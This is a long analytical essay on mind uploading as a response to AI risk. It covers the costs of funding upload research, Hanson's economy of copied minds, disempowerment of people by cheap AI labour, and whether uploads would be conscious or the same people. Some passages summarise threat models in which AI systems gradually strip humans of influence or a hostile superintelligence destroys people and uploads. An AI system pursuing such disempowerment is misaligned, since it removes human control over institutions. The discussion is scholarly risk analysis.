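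Reducing the risk of extinction by three in a million would still matter a lot. With eight billion people alive, it would save 24,000 lives in expectation, at about $4,000 each. Whether that is a good use of $100 million depends on what else the money could do and whether the research also adds to the risk.

The calculation is too generous because it treats the danger as over once the uploads exist. They would still have to solve alignment, and the halt would have to last until they did. If this took them ten years of thought at five times human speed, *T* would increase by two years, from 12 months to 36, and the most that $100 million could achieve would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%.

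### What would change the answer

A much longer halt could change the result greatly. The memo's twelve months are based on the assumption that something close to AGI does most of the neuroscience. A halt that began before then, as MIRI wants, would leave the work to human scientists with weaker AI, who might need decades. But their earlier work would no longer become obsolete as soon as AGI arrived. If uploads would take 25 years and early funding could shorten that by five years, the formula gives a maximum of about 7%, because it depends only on the fraction of the wait that the funding removes.

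The world would have to sustain such a halt for a generation, and some other disaster might strike in the meantime. Bostrom thought a ten-year delay would add very little risk of this kind. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for a reading group on his book, reports Kenzi Amodei's objection that dangers other than AI may be larger than they seem. Astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, which may mean that something destroys nearly all of them before they spread through space. A runaway AI is unlikely to be the cause, because it would probably spread visibly itself. A commenter replied that an AI could destroy its makers and then not spread. Amodei's argument is very speculative, but a plan that takes decades has to allow for unidentified dangers.

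The memo's author thinks that spending as much on uploads as is spent on AI, hundreds of billions of dollars a year, would bring them significantly closer, but considers such spending unlikely before AGI. By the author's figures, an extra billion dollars would bring them only about half a month closer. Schons wrote in Asimov Press that success depends on new technical breakthroughs as well as a concerted effort to industrialise neuroscience. He also doubts that AI can speed up the whole process dramatically, because so many steps involve handling real tissue. If he is right, the twelve-month estimate is too short, but early spending on laboratories, microscopes and trained staff would keep more of its value after AGI.

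The cost of running uploads would matter much less for a task that needed human judgement, but uploads would be worth paying for only if the task needed a human mind faster or more intelligent than any living person's. Suppose governments would not release an advanced AI until people they trusted had examined its aims for a year. Ten uploads could do this for about $3.5 billion, which is affordable for a decision of that importance, but ordinary people could do it for far less.

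A fivefold increase in speed is a small advantage when governments can hire more people, so the plan depends mainly on making the uploads more intelligent. Bostrom noted that long experience of human minds is little help in predicting how an upload would respond to such changes, and a carefully designed AI might be more predictable.

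## The argument that an economy of copies would displace people

Uploads could displace everyone else without anyone planning it, by doing the same work for less money. The economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that loyal copies of one person would seize power, has described such an economy. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) gave the basic reasoning, and *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) added the detail ("em" is his word for an emulation). He doesn't think the result would be a disaster. But his scenario supports a more pessimistic argument, in which people lose their income, then their influence over governments, and finally their property, while the minds that replace them might suffer or feel nothing.

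### Why wages would fall

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have her skills but none of her possessions. She might agree if she thought the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers earn far more than an upload needs, the copy could even borrow the money for its own hardware and repay it from its wages. The copying continues until wages fall to about the lowest amount she would accept. This would happen even if only a small fraction of uploads were willing to be copied, as long as there were too many of them to agree to keep wages high. Many lawyers would lose their jobs even though there were more lawyers than ever, and a large fraction of those still working would be copies of her.

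Hanson gave Gizmodo a rule for where the wage would settle. It has to cover the upload's hardware, a share of the cost of training it, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. If hardware costs *c* an hour, training costs *T*, *N* copies each work *H* hours, and the extra payment is *m* an hour, the wage is

w = c + T/(N · H) + m

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hardware costs $5 an hour, training an upload as an accountant costs $1 million, each copy works 10,000 hours, and the extra payment is $1 an hour. A single copy would have to charge $106 an hour, including $100 for training, so a human accountant who charges $40 would be cheaper. With 1,000 copies, training adds only 10 cents an hour and the wage falls to $6.10, which is too little for a person who needs $10 an hour for food and rent.

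Making the uploads think faster would not change the wage much. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Hanson reasons that an upload running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power, which costs about twice as much. It also finishes sooner, so the work a normal-speed upload does in an hour still costs $5. The price of hardware matters far more. Detailed uploads on 2026 chips are estimated to cost thousands of dollars an hour, and at that price the lawyer and the accountant would both keep their jobs.

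### How fast the economy would grow

In *The Age of Em*, the typical upload runs at 1,000 times human speed and works perhaps twelve hours of every day it experiences. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware by the time 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. The economy doubles every few weeks. The era lasts a year or two by the calendar, or one or two thousand years of experience for the typical upload.

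The growth figure is based partly on history. Hanson argued in Angle Journal (2015) that the economy has moved abruptly from one era to the next, each time growing over a hundred times faster than before. Another such jump would make the economy double every month or faster. But Hanson counts only three eras so far (foraging, farming and industry), and two jumps are very little to extrapolate from.

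Hanson's other reason is that factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines, so a shortage of labour would no longer hold back growth. He estimates the doubling time partly from how long factories need to produce their own mass in new equipment. This is a better argument, but it assumes that factories making advanced chips could expand as quickly as the rest, and building one today takes years. Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. The wage argument would still hold if growth were much slower, as long as copies became cheap.

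### Living on investments

Hanson expects that people with bodies will be unable to earn wages but will live comfortably anyway. Total wealth would rise even as wages fell, so anyone who owned shares, land or loans to uploads could stop working and keep getting richer. In 1994 he advised readers to diversify their savings and look for ways to trade part of their future wages for other assets. People with nothing to invest would need help. He thought governments should tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning uploading, because if one country banned it, another would develop it.

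Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about any world with cheap substitutes for human workers, light regulation and secure property. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 17*, another post from the reading group on his book, capital would earn all of the income, and people who owned no capital might depend on charity or redistribution.

However, income from savings is less secure than it sounds. A government that needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army has reasons to listen to them, and these reasons would mostly disappear. Elections might not help either, because anyone who could afford more copies could create more voters. Hanson thinks one vote per upload would work badly and considers weighting votes by speed, which would give a typical upload 1,000 times as much say as a person. People would then own a lot of property under laws that others could change.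 If they lost it, they would have no wages to fall back on and no way to force anyone to return it.

Hanson compares people in this position with today's retirees, whom workers rarely kill or rob. In 1994 he asked why short people don't kill tall people. He suggested that short people have tall friends and know that another group, such as blond people, might be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wanted uploads and people to work, lend and trade through the same institutions. He also expects uploads to have a selfish reason to protect savings, because their minds would become inflexible after a few centuries of experience and they would have to retire too.

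This is a good reason to doubt that uploads would suddenly confiscate everything, but the difference in speed makes gradual losses dangerous. Suppose uploads tax the wealth of people who don't work at 1% per year, with years counted as uploads experience them. At 1,000 times human speed, uploads experience a thousand years in one calendar year. An economy that doubles every month grows by only about 0.8% in each of those thousand years. A person whose investments kept pace with the economy before tax would lose over 80% of their money in a calendar year in which the economy grew 4,000-fold. They would have less than nine hours to respond to each annual budget. The tax might look moderate to the uploads who voted for it. Hanson acknowledges part of this problem when he says that instability in the faster civilisation limits how long slow retirees and humans can expect to live.

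*Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading group, presents a more optimistic view. It says people would do well if they had some investments, didn't lose too much of their property to theft or clever manoeuvring, and didn't have too many children, and it doesn't rate these risks as large. A commenter proposed giving all the copies of one person a single vote and a single basic income, so that nobody could gain political power by copying themselves. Another replied that this requires an authority strong enough to enforce it. Governments would find enforcement easiest before uploads outnumbered people, which might give them a few months in Hanson's economy.

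Even if people lost everything, this would arguably not be an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense if trillions of uploads flourished in their place. So the argument depends heavily on what the uploads' lives would be like.

### Whether the uploads would enjoy their lives

Hanson thinks most ems would be glad to exist. They would be poor in that their wages would barely cover their hardware, but they needn't suffer hunger, pain or illness, and they would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual places. He also says productive people tend to be happier. He asks readers who find this future repellent to look at it from the ems' point of view before disowning them, as parents should before disowning a child. He compares these readers to the foragers who despised the farmers' way of life and the farmers who despised that of industrial workers.

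Hanson also points out that near-subsistence wages were normal for most people until a few hundred years ago. In a critical review, Econlib (2016) said his efforts to calm readers' fears "consistently backfire" and gave this point as an example.

The ems' own approval is weaker evidence than it seems, because if employers choose workers for their willingness to accept a hard life, the workers' satisfaction partly reflects how they were chosen. In 1994 Hanson expected lenders to look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. He thought someone might use the equivalent of drugs or torture to produce such values faster, repeating the experiment from the same saved mind, though he didn't advocate it.

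In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned against judging uploads' working lives simply by imagining how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our families again. He thought that how people feel at work now was somewhat more relevant. Employers would probably select uploads who liked working, but it is unclear whether happiness makes anyone work harder.

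Bostrom was more worried about the longer run, when engineers might be able to replace parts of a mind with cheaper software. Suppose a worker without curiosity or a sense of humour can do an accountant's job on hardware that costs $4.90 an hour. If competition forces the wage down to $4.90, an upload that costs $5 an hour to run can no longer pay for its computer. Enjoyment would disappear without anyone objecting to it, and so could consciousness if it were an unnecessary expense. Bostrom imagined a society more advanced than any in history with nobody to benefit from it, "a Disneyland with no children". That would be an existential disaster even if the factories kept running forever.

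This requires consciousness to use resources and to be unnecessary for the work. Nobody knows whether either is true. Evolution produced conscious humans, but Bostrom pointed out that traits that evolved under past conditions may not survive selection under new ones.

Bostrom's scenario also requires engineers to understand minds well enough to redesign them. In Hanson's scenario, they can make only small adjustments. He thinks ems might lose some of their interest in art, sex or parenting but probably wouldn't completely lose any major human capacity. In his 1994 account, the upload era ends when engineers learn to modify minds substantially. Both could therefore be right, since Hanson's optimism mostly concerns the one or two years his scenario covers and Bostrom's fear mostly concerns what comes afterward.

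### Copies that somebody owns

Conscious uploads could also exist in enormous numbers and have terrible lives. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) discusses how vulnerable they would be, since anyone who controls the computer can copy, change or erase the mind running on it. It proposes a principle of analogy, under which an emulated animal should be treated as the real animal should be. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his example that if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Researchers will probably emulate animals before people, so they will face this question well before anyone can put an upload to work.

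The first human emulations might be worse off than later ones. Gizmodo reports an argument that the first machines capable of conscious experience could have severe mental defects and suffer from them, with no one on any ethics committee to represent them.

Once uploads worked well, their owners might have a financial reason to mistreat them. Econlib (2016) published an argument that self-interest would lead people who copy uploads to enslave the copies unless a law or moral rule prevented it. Employers don't know exactly how much each ordinary worker could do. With uploads, they could make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death to see how much they can do, then punish every other copy that does less. They could also choose docile people to copy.

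Hanson replies that when wages are this low, owning a slave is hardly more profitable than hiring a worker. In the accountant example, the owner saves at most the extra payment of $1 an hour. But this reply doesn't account for threats. If fear made the accountant work 30% harder, the extra work would be worth $1.83 an hour, nearly twice the $1 saved. Fear might well make some workers less productive, especially in creative jobs, but an owner could test this on copies.

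Laws against slavery would reduce the danger but not remove it. Hanson warned in 1994 that an upload who lost one copy to thieves might end up with millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves in various hidden corners", and that torture would leave no direct physical evidence. The philosopher Chomanski, building on Sandberg's paper, looks to institutions to protect such minds.

Even a lawful economy would delete workers constantly. Hanson expects "spurs", copies that exist for a few hours to do one task, to do most of the work. He thinks ems would see a spur's end as something they had chosen not to remember, and writes, "When life is cheap, death can be cheap as well." Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes this line and responds, "Really?" The publisher's summary of Sandberg's paper, *Can software suffer?* (2014), lists killing one copy while others keep running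 among the unsettled questions. If such deletion is as bad as killing a person, Hanson's economy would involve more deaths each day than any war. If it is closer to forgetting an afternoon, the coercion of copies matters far more than their deletion. A system of forced labour that nobody could ever end would be a permanent tyranny of the kind Bostrom's definition covers.

### If AI does the work more cheaply

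Hanson's scenario depends on human minds staying valuable after computers can run them. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he said he had asked AI researchers with at least twenty years' experience how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10%, which implies two to four centuries for the whole distance. If strong AI comes sooner and does the accountant's job for 50 cents an hour, employers have little reason to pay $6.10 for an upload, and an economy of copied people may never form.

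This is the most serious objection to the claim that uploads would displace people, but it gives those people no protection. They would be competing with the 50-cent machine instead. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the wage argument without any uploads. The number of AI workers could grow much faster than the railways, buildings and other equipment that workers use, so each additional worker would add less. In a standard economic model, where *K* is the amount of equipment, *L* the number of workers and α about one third, the wage is proportional to

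(K/L)^α

If equipment doubles while the workforce grows a thousandfold, wages fall to about an eighth of their old level. To offset this, better technology would have to make the whole economy about eight times as productive.

The economist Tyler Cowen, whom *Superintelligence 17* quotes, expects that smart machines will always complement some kind of human work. He describes a doctor who becomes a therapist, friend and motivational coach, employed by people whom the machines have made rich. The post replies that once a machine can do everything a person can, it is hard to see how a person could earn more than the machine costs to run. Some patients would surely pay extra for human company, but that may not be enough to employ billions of people.

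*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from wages to governments and culture. It argues that institutions have served people partly because they needed people to take part. As AI replaces workers, officials, artists and companions, that need weakens, and people who lose influence in one area find it harder to resist losing it in others. For example, a company that no longer employs many people can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that favour AI. According to the paper, this process could end in an irreversible loss of human influence, and possibly in extinction, even if no machine plots a takeover or improves suddenly.

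Their account explains how lost income leads to lost political power, a step that Hanson's comparison with retirees largely leaves out. Property ownership would also differ between the two worlds. Uploads could become legal owners and voters, whereas AI systems might own nothing, in which case people would legally own everything the machines produced. That could protect people for longer, if they could still understand and control the companies they owned. But uploads would remember having had parents, bodies and human friends, so they might want to keep people alive even after people were no longer useful to them. AI systems would have no such memories, and if they weren't conscious, replacing people with them could lead directly to Bostrom's empty Disneyland.

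## Whether humanity would survive uploading itself

People who were losing their income and influence to machines might try to keep up by becoming machines themselves. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) says that anyone who wants to match the speed and capacity of non-biological minds in the long run will probably have to give up their biological brain entirely. They could replace it a piece at a time, or have it scanned and then enhance the copy. Chalmers says he would be happy to upload gradually if the alternative were keeping a brain that grew ever slower by comparison.

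Chalmers first wrote this in a 2010 article about the singularity, the idea that machines will design more intelligent machines until some are far beyond human intelligence. Prinz (2012), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objected that the article's reasoning implied that the singularity had already happened, in which case "we are doomed". As Chalmers explains in *The Singularity*, if superintelligent beings exist, we are probably living in one of their simulations, and Prinz thought they would probably destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers answered that they would probably run millions of simulations without watching them, as people leave programs running overnight, and that an unwatched simulation would be little danger to them.

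Prinz also thinks ordinary disasters may destroy humanity first. The Brains Blog's *The Singularity, Again* reports a talk in which he called extinction more likely than the singularity and suggested that a pandemic, a botched experiment or a depressed teenager with a tiny nuclear weapon could cause it. Chalmers could accept this, since he had claimed only that the singularity would come if nothing prevented it.

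In the same talk, Prinz objected that a machine organised like a conscious being need not itself be conscious. If he is right, Chalmers's way of keeping up with machines could be fatal. Humanity would die out while trying to save itself if advanced AI put everyone under pressure to upload, the procedure destroyed the brain, and the uploads either felt nothing or were new people with the old people's memories. The uploads would still report that everything had gone well.

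Most disasters frighten the survivors into changing course, but if uploads were unconscious, people might never find out. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, hardly anyone will doubt that such people are conscious. Unconscious uploads that behaved the same way, and said they were conscious, would be just as convincing.

The pressure to upload could be weak for a long time. Hardly anyone could afford to run as a detailed upload on 2026 hardware, and if AI is already cheaper and more capable, even a successful upload won't be able to compete with it. People might still want to upload to escape ageing and disease, but the extinction argument holds only if nearly everyone uploads or the rest die out for some other reason.

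### Functionalism and gradual replacement

A being is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if there is something it is like to be that being. Functionalists think this depends on how the being's parts work together. Their account of beliefs is fairly convincing: seeing rain makes someone believe it is raining, and that belief, combined with a wish to stay dry, makes them pick up an umbrella. If a state of a silicon circuit did the same job, it seems reasonable to call it the same belief. Experiences are harder to explain this way because, as Mandelbaum (2022) points out in *Everything and More*, the experience of seeing green doesn't seem to be a matter of doing a job.

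Chalmers admits that nobody has any idea how a computer could be conscious. But nobody knows how a mass of neurons could be conscious either, and he sees no difference between the two that would explain why only neurons could be. In his main argument for conscious uploads, he imagines gradually replacing a brain's neurons with artificial devices, and he assumes that such a device could do everything a neuron does to the cells around it.

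1. A device replaces one neuron and sends out exactly the signals that the neuron would have sent. The rest of the brain carries on as before.
2. The person therefore behaves as they would have done anyway, and still claims to be conscious.
3. Devices replace more and more neurons until none are left. The person's behaviour never changes as a result.
4. Along the way, the person's consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain.
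5. If it vanished suddenly, one neuron would make the difference between a full mental life and none. Engineers could replace that neuron in ten smaller parts, and then replace the crucial part in ten smaller ones. Either the change would turn out to be gradual after all, or a minute speck of matter would switch off the whole mind, which is very hard to believe.
6. If it faded, some people would be only partly conscious. They might see in black and white, for example, while sincerely insisting that they saw every colour, even though their reasoning worked normally. Chalmers finds this implausible too.
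7. So consciousness probably remains, and the final, wholly artificial system is conscious.

Chalmers adds that the system would probably have the same kinds of experience as the original brain. If a person's silicon circuit produced blue where their neurons had produced red, a switch could move them back and forth between the two, and their whole field of view would change colour without their noticing.

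Most of the disagreement is about fading. The devices guarantee that the person will insist nothing has changed, whatever has happened, so this insistence is not evidence against fading. Chalmers relies instead on the claim that a conscious being with a healthy mind couldn't be so badly wrong about its own experience. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, thinks it could. People with Alzheimer's disease often notice what they have lost only when they fail at something they used to do easily. A person whose implants took over each lost ability would never fail, so their mind could shrink without their finding out.

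Some people who go blind after brain damage insist that they can still see, so people can be this badly wrong about their own experience. But the example is less useful to Agar than it first appears, because the damage has also affected these people's judgement, whereas Chalmers's half-replaced person reasons perfectly well.

In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen calls the fading qualia argument possibly the strongest argument that consciousness doesn't depend on any particular material ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). He doubts its conclusion because it would apply even to a correctly organised system of beer cans and string. His response assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries, much as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. It also assumes that conscious brain activity works as a whole and isn't the sum of separate contributions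 from each neuron. If both assumptions are true, a person might pass through a stage where they were neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, without first ceasing to experience colours and then sounds. Chalmers could reply that the person would still fail to notice their consciousness ending, even if it ended vaguely, but this is less strange than a clear-headed person being plainly wrong about what they see.

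The gradual replacement argument makes conscious uploads more plausible, but only if each replacement part matches the original in every way that affects the rest of the brain. A model that leaves out signalling molecules or learns by slightly different rules doesn't meet this condition, so the argument is no evidence either way about whether it would feel anything.

### Theories that rule out conscious uploads

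Searle's best-known argument against conscious computers is the Chinese Room. He imagines sitting in a room with a rule book that tells him how to respond to any string of Chinese characters people pass in to him. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. He argues that a computer following a program is in the same position. This seems too quick, because a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in their head does. The whole system, including Searle and the rule book, might likewise understand Chinese even though Searle doesn't.

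Biological theorists think consciousness depends on the brain's particular electrical and chemical machinery. Mandelbaum compares their view with two leading functionalist theories. On the higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious when its owner has a thought about it. On the global workspace theory, it is conscious when many processes, such as speech and reasoning, can use it at once. An upload could satisfy either theory, because computers can monitor their own states and share information between processes.

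One argument for the biological view comes from an experiment on vision. Subjects briefly saw three rows of four letters. If the experimenter then pointed them to any one row, they could name three or four of its letters, but without that cue they could name only three or four of all twelve. The philosopher Ned Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve letters, even though most never became available to report, and concludes that consciousness can't simply be availability. A functionalist could answer that every letter was available in one sense, since the subjects could have named it if the experimenter had chosen its row. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is still a serious possibility, not that it is true.

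Mandelbaum also worries about the brain chemistry that a connectome leaves out. Drugs can make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without altering the brain's wiring. He concludes that functionalists have to look for the important functions below the level of whole neurons, perhaps far below, and that the further down they go, the more a scan has to record. Zanichelli and colleagues already want to measure brain chemistry, so for them this means a harder and more expensive project, though an upload that had to copy every molecule would probably be out of reach.

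Mandelbaum also argues that uploads without feelings might not want anything, and so might do nothing, because desire seems to involve feeling a certain way. He adds that a copy of an energetic person that left out the chemistry behind that energy might be "a sickly sloth." These failures would be terrible for the first volunteers but would pose little risk to humanity, because everyone would see them and stop uploading. All of humanity could make the same mistake only if uploads acted normally and felt nothing. However, an upload that acted normally in every situation for years must have reproduced much of what the brain does, which makes it more likely to feel something, unless consciousness depends on the material the brain is made of.

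According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects inside a system, so normal behaviour is not a good guide to whether someone is conscious. Supporters measure how far those causes and effects form a single whole with a quantity called Φ (phi). Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, report that standard computers lack the required structure on this view. A person with a brain full of silicon neurons, each wired to its neighbours like the original, could then remain conscious. If engineers moved the same calculations to an ordinary data centre, the person's consciousness might disappear even though their behaviour stayed the same. Chalmers's argument doesn't clearly exclude this, because replacing neurons one at a time inside the head preserves much more of the physical structure than running a program that describes them. To extend his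 argument to the data centre, he has to assume that only the pattern of inputs and outputs matters, which these theorists reject.

Bekkers and Ciaunica go further and call uploading "incoherent". They defend biological idealism, the view that experience is the basic stuff of reality and matter is how it appears from outside. In their view, a separate subject exists only where something actively maintains its own boundary against decay, which living things do by continually making their own parts. An AI runs on parts made by others, so they argue that it has no boundary of its own and no inner life. Copying a brain's pattern into a computer would therefore produce only a detailed description of the brain, with no experience of its own.

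Their paper shows that uploading fails if biological idealism is true, but it gives people who don't already accept that view little reason to believe its conclusion. They acknowledge that evidence alone can't settle which view of reality is right, and prefer theirs because they find it simpler and more coherent. They also point out that a simulated kidney doesn't filter blood. Chalmers answers this kind of comparison by arguing that although a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer is a matter of organisation. The kidney comparison works only if consciousness is more like wetness than like computing, which is the point in dispute.

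Bekkers and Ciaunica say their view makes a testable prediction about gradually replacing neurons. But if the replacements are perfect, the person will behave identically whoever is right. A useful test would have to find an effect of consciousness that careful copying of the neurons doesn't reproduce. Finding one would be a serious problem for functionalists and for anyone planning to upload.

### Whether the upload is the same person

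Even a conscious upload might not be the same person as the one who was uploaded. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin of himself. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but Chalmers would still be dead if someone killed him.

Philosophers who hold a psychological view of identity think a person continues as long as enough of their memories, plans and character carry on in the right way. On a biological view, a person continues only as long as their brain or body does. Derek Parfit thought that strict identity wasn't what people should care about, and that having the right psychological connection to someone in the future is about as good as surviving, even if that person isn't strictly you.

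Suppose a machine scans a man called Dave without harming him. There are now two people who remember being Dave, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's house and friends, because he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is only a copy while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. Anyone who reasons this way will refuse a scan that destroys the brain.

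One reply is that Dave continues as whoever is most closely related to him afterwards, which is BioDave if the body survives and DigiDave if it doesn't. On this theory, if a technician in another building forgets to destroy the body, DigiDave is a new person with false memories of a childhood, even though nothing about DigiDave himself is different.

Suppose that the scan destroys Dave's brain and a computer starts two uploads from it. Each has the same memories and an equally good claim to be him. They can't both be strictly identical to Dave, because they would then be identical to each other, and their lives may diverge. Under the closest-relation theory, the two uploads tie, so Dave apparently dies if the technician starts two uploads but survives if they start only one. Parfit's view handles this case much better, because it implies that Dave has what matters in survival twice over and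 that the second copy does him no harm. It leaves practical problems, such as who gets Dave's house, but those seem like questions for a court. For a biological theorist, Dave died during the scan and the number of copies makes no difference.

Gradual replacement is the best case for survival. Suppose doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, or about 330 neurons a second. If Dave*n* is the person after *n* months, it seems that each Dave*n*+1 is the same person as Dave*n*. If so, Dave100, whose brain is entirely artificial, is the same person as Dave. Anyone who disagrees has to identify the month in which he died, and if the replacements were small enough, they would have to say that losing one neuron can kill. They could instead say that he died gradually, but people's brains replace much of their matter over the years anyway, and hardly anyone thinks this is slowly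 killing them.

Chalmers then speeds up the procedure. If Dave survives when it takes years, he should also survive when it takes a few hours, at roughly eight million neurons a second, or a few minutes. The fastest version replaces the whole brain at once, which closely resembles scanning it, destroying it and starting an upload. A critic can answer that the stages in between keep Dave alive. Most people would call a ship the same ship after sailors replace its planks one by one, but an identical ship built from scratch is a new one.

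The philosopher Susan Schneider, who has written about uploading and identity with Joseph Corabi, says in Nautilus' *Would You Have Any Cosmetic Neurology Done* that an upload wouldn't be conscious and wouldn't be you, and that uploading would be "not a route to digital immortality but suicide". Drawing on her work, Mandelbaum asks whether an upload would even be a second example of the same type of mind, let alone the original. The distinction matters because many machines can run the same program, but a person seems to be more like a single run of it. Copying the program wouldn't keep that run going after the original machine stopped.

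Another reason to doubt survival is that an uploaded person does not follow a continuous path through space. Somebody who moves from London to Paris passes through the places in between, but uploading sends only information about a person from their skull to a data centre, and that information could go to ten data centres at once. This objection is strong for anyone who thinks of a person as an object. It matters less on Parfit's view, which does not require the same object to arrive.

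In the 2009 survey of philosophers that Shulman drew on, answers about teleportation depended heavily on the respondent's theory of identity. Chalmers reports that among those who favoured a psychological view, 67% thought the person survives and 22% thought they die. Among those who favoured a biological view, 12% chose survival and 70% chose death. The survey had no question about uploading, which changes what a person consists of as well as where they are. Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person would survive a destructive scan, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to have one.

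Gradual uploading gives the best chance of survival but is also the hardest method to build. It would require billions of tiny machines, each of which learned to imitate a living neuron before replacing it. Scanning a preserved brain in thin slices is much closer to what laboratories do now, but it leaves a gap between the end of the brain and the start of the upload. It therefore loses the continuous stream of consciousness that makes the case for surviving gradual uploading persuasive.

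### Which outcomes would be extinction

If everyone uploaded and every biological body died, there would be three main possibilities.

| The uploads are | People alive before uploading | Humanity |
|---|---|---|
| conscious and the same people | survive | continues without *Homo sapiens* |
| conscious but new people | all die | survives only if conscious successors count |
| not conscious | all die | extinct on nearly any view |

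In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli argues that writers on existential risk rarely explain who "we" are, and that the answer determines what counts as our extinction. According to animalism, each of us is a human organism. An organism can't become a program, so if everyone uploaded, humanity would be extinct even if the uploads were conscious and happy. If we are instead minds, and minds can run on computers, everyone could give up their biological bodies without humanity going extinct.

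Some writers define humanity more broadly than *Homo sapiens*. Toby Ord includes any new kinds of moral agent that humans give rise to. Hilary Greaves says it would not in itself be cause for concern if our descendants evolved into a different species. Sauchelli considers a definition that covers humans and suitably related biological descendants, but notes that anyone who expects to survive as an upload can't consistently use it, because their own survival would then count as extinction. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns would require human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. Sauchelli is unconvinced that the bodies matter so much.

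On a broad definition, any conscious being with the right sort of mind is human. Some de novo AI might then count as human, and if it replaced everyone, humanity might not have gone extinct. Sauchelli accepts this possibility on some psychological theories, but is not convinced that digital consciousness like ours is possible and therefore doubts that today's AI systems qualify. Uploads have a better claim to being human than other machines because each would carry on the memories and plans of someone who had lived, though the strength of that claim depends on how faithful the copy is. If memory is essential to who we are, wiping everyone's memories would be an extinction even if every body stayed healthy.

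The middle row of the table is the hardest to judge. On Bostrom's definition, a world of flourishing new people might not count as an existential disaster. But eight billion people would have died, most of them believing they were about to wake up. Hanson seems relatively untroubled by a related outcome. In Econlib's *Robin's answers to my three questions* (2016), he rated possible futures from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). He gave 5 to a future that reaches an economy of uploads, and 4.9 to one in which biological humans also die out a year later. He gave only 2 to a future in which humans carry on without AI until they die out naturally. The post's author thought this treated imminent human extinction as a minor drawback of progress.

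Those ratings make sense for someone who mainly values how far civilisation goes and how many minds eventually live in it. They leave out almost everything that people alive at the time could lose. A definition of extinction can't settle this disagreement, because a procedure that kills everybody who undergoes it is a catastrophe for those people under any definition. Replacing them with happy successors doesn't mean they agreed to it.

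### Agar's wager

People may have to decide whether to upload before philosophers have settled any of this. Agar argues that they should refuse, and calls his argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's argument that it is prudent to believe in God. If you refuse and uploading would have worked, you miss remarkable improvements but still live. If you accept and it doesn't work, you die and an unconscious machine replaces you. Agar thinks that even someone who is 80% confident that computers can think should refuse.

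Let *p* be the probability that uploading kills you, *U* the value of life as an upload and *B* the value of staying biological. If death counts as zero, uploading is the better bet only if

(1 − p) · U > B

With a 20% chance of death, life as an upload would have to be more than 1.25 times as good as the alternative. That isn't a very demanding requirement, so most of Agar's case depends on his reasons for thinking that life as an upload would be hardly better. He expects medicine to extend biological life enormously before anyone can upload, and safer brain implants to provide much of what people want from becoming machines. Further gains would matter less, just as most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. An upload might also become so different that it no longer cared about its children, which a parent has good reason to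 fear now.

It would be hard to reduce *p* by experiment. Agar imagines surgeons replacing the part of a brain that does multiplication. The patient still gets 25 for five times five, but can't tell whether the implant is thinking or just delivering answers. Asking uploads whether they are conscious wouldn't help, since they would say yes either way. Agar adds that consciousness might have a speed limit. Many of the brain's fastest processes, such as the calculations that let someone catch a ball, are unconscious, so an upload that ran fast enough to compete with AI might have no experiences even if a slower one did. This is speculative, but if it is true, the people under the most pressure to keep up with AI would face the greatest risk.

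Agar makes an exception for the dying, who have little to lose. The same reasoning applies to everybody if AI is dangerous enough. Suppose that people who refuse have a probability *r* of dying because of AI or hostile uploads, while people who upload successfully have a probability *s* of the same fate. If the two kinds of life are equally good, uploading is better only if

(1 − p)(1 − s) > 1 − r

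If uploads were perfectly safe from AI, a 20% chance that uploading kills you would be worth taking once refusing was more than 20% likely to be fatal. But a hostile superintelligence could probably delete uploads as easily as it could kill people. If uploading is 20% likely to kill you (*p*), AI is 30% likely to destroy you once you are uploaded (*s*), and refusing is 40% likely to be fatal (*r*), you have a 56% chance of surviving if you upload and a 60% chance if you refuse. So uploading is worth the risk only if it provides a good deal of protection, and an upload that thinks only five times as fast as a person may get very little.

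Agar's own view of the future makes refusing to upload more dangerous than his wager suggests. He doubts that uploads and people could keep a stable peace if the uploads grew more powerful at an accelerating rate while people stayed roughly the same. For the same reason, he distrusts the apparently safe option of making a copy and keeping the original brain. The person doesn't risk dying in the procedure, but helps create a powerful competitor that may not be conscious and may not stay friendly.

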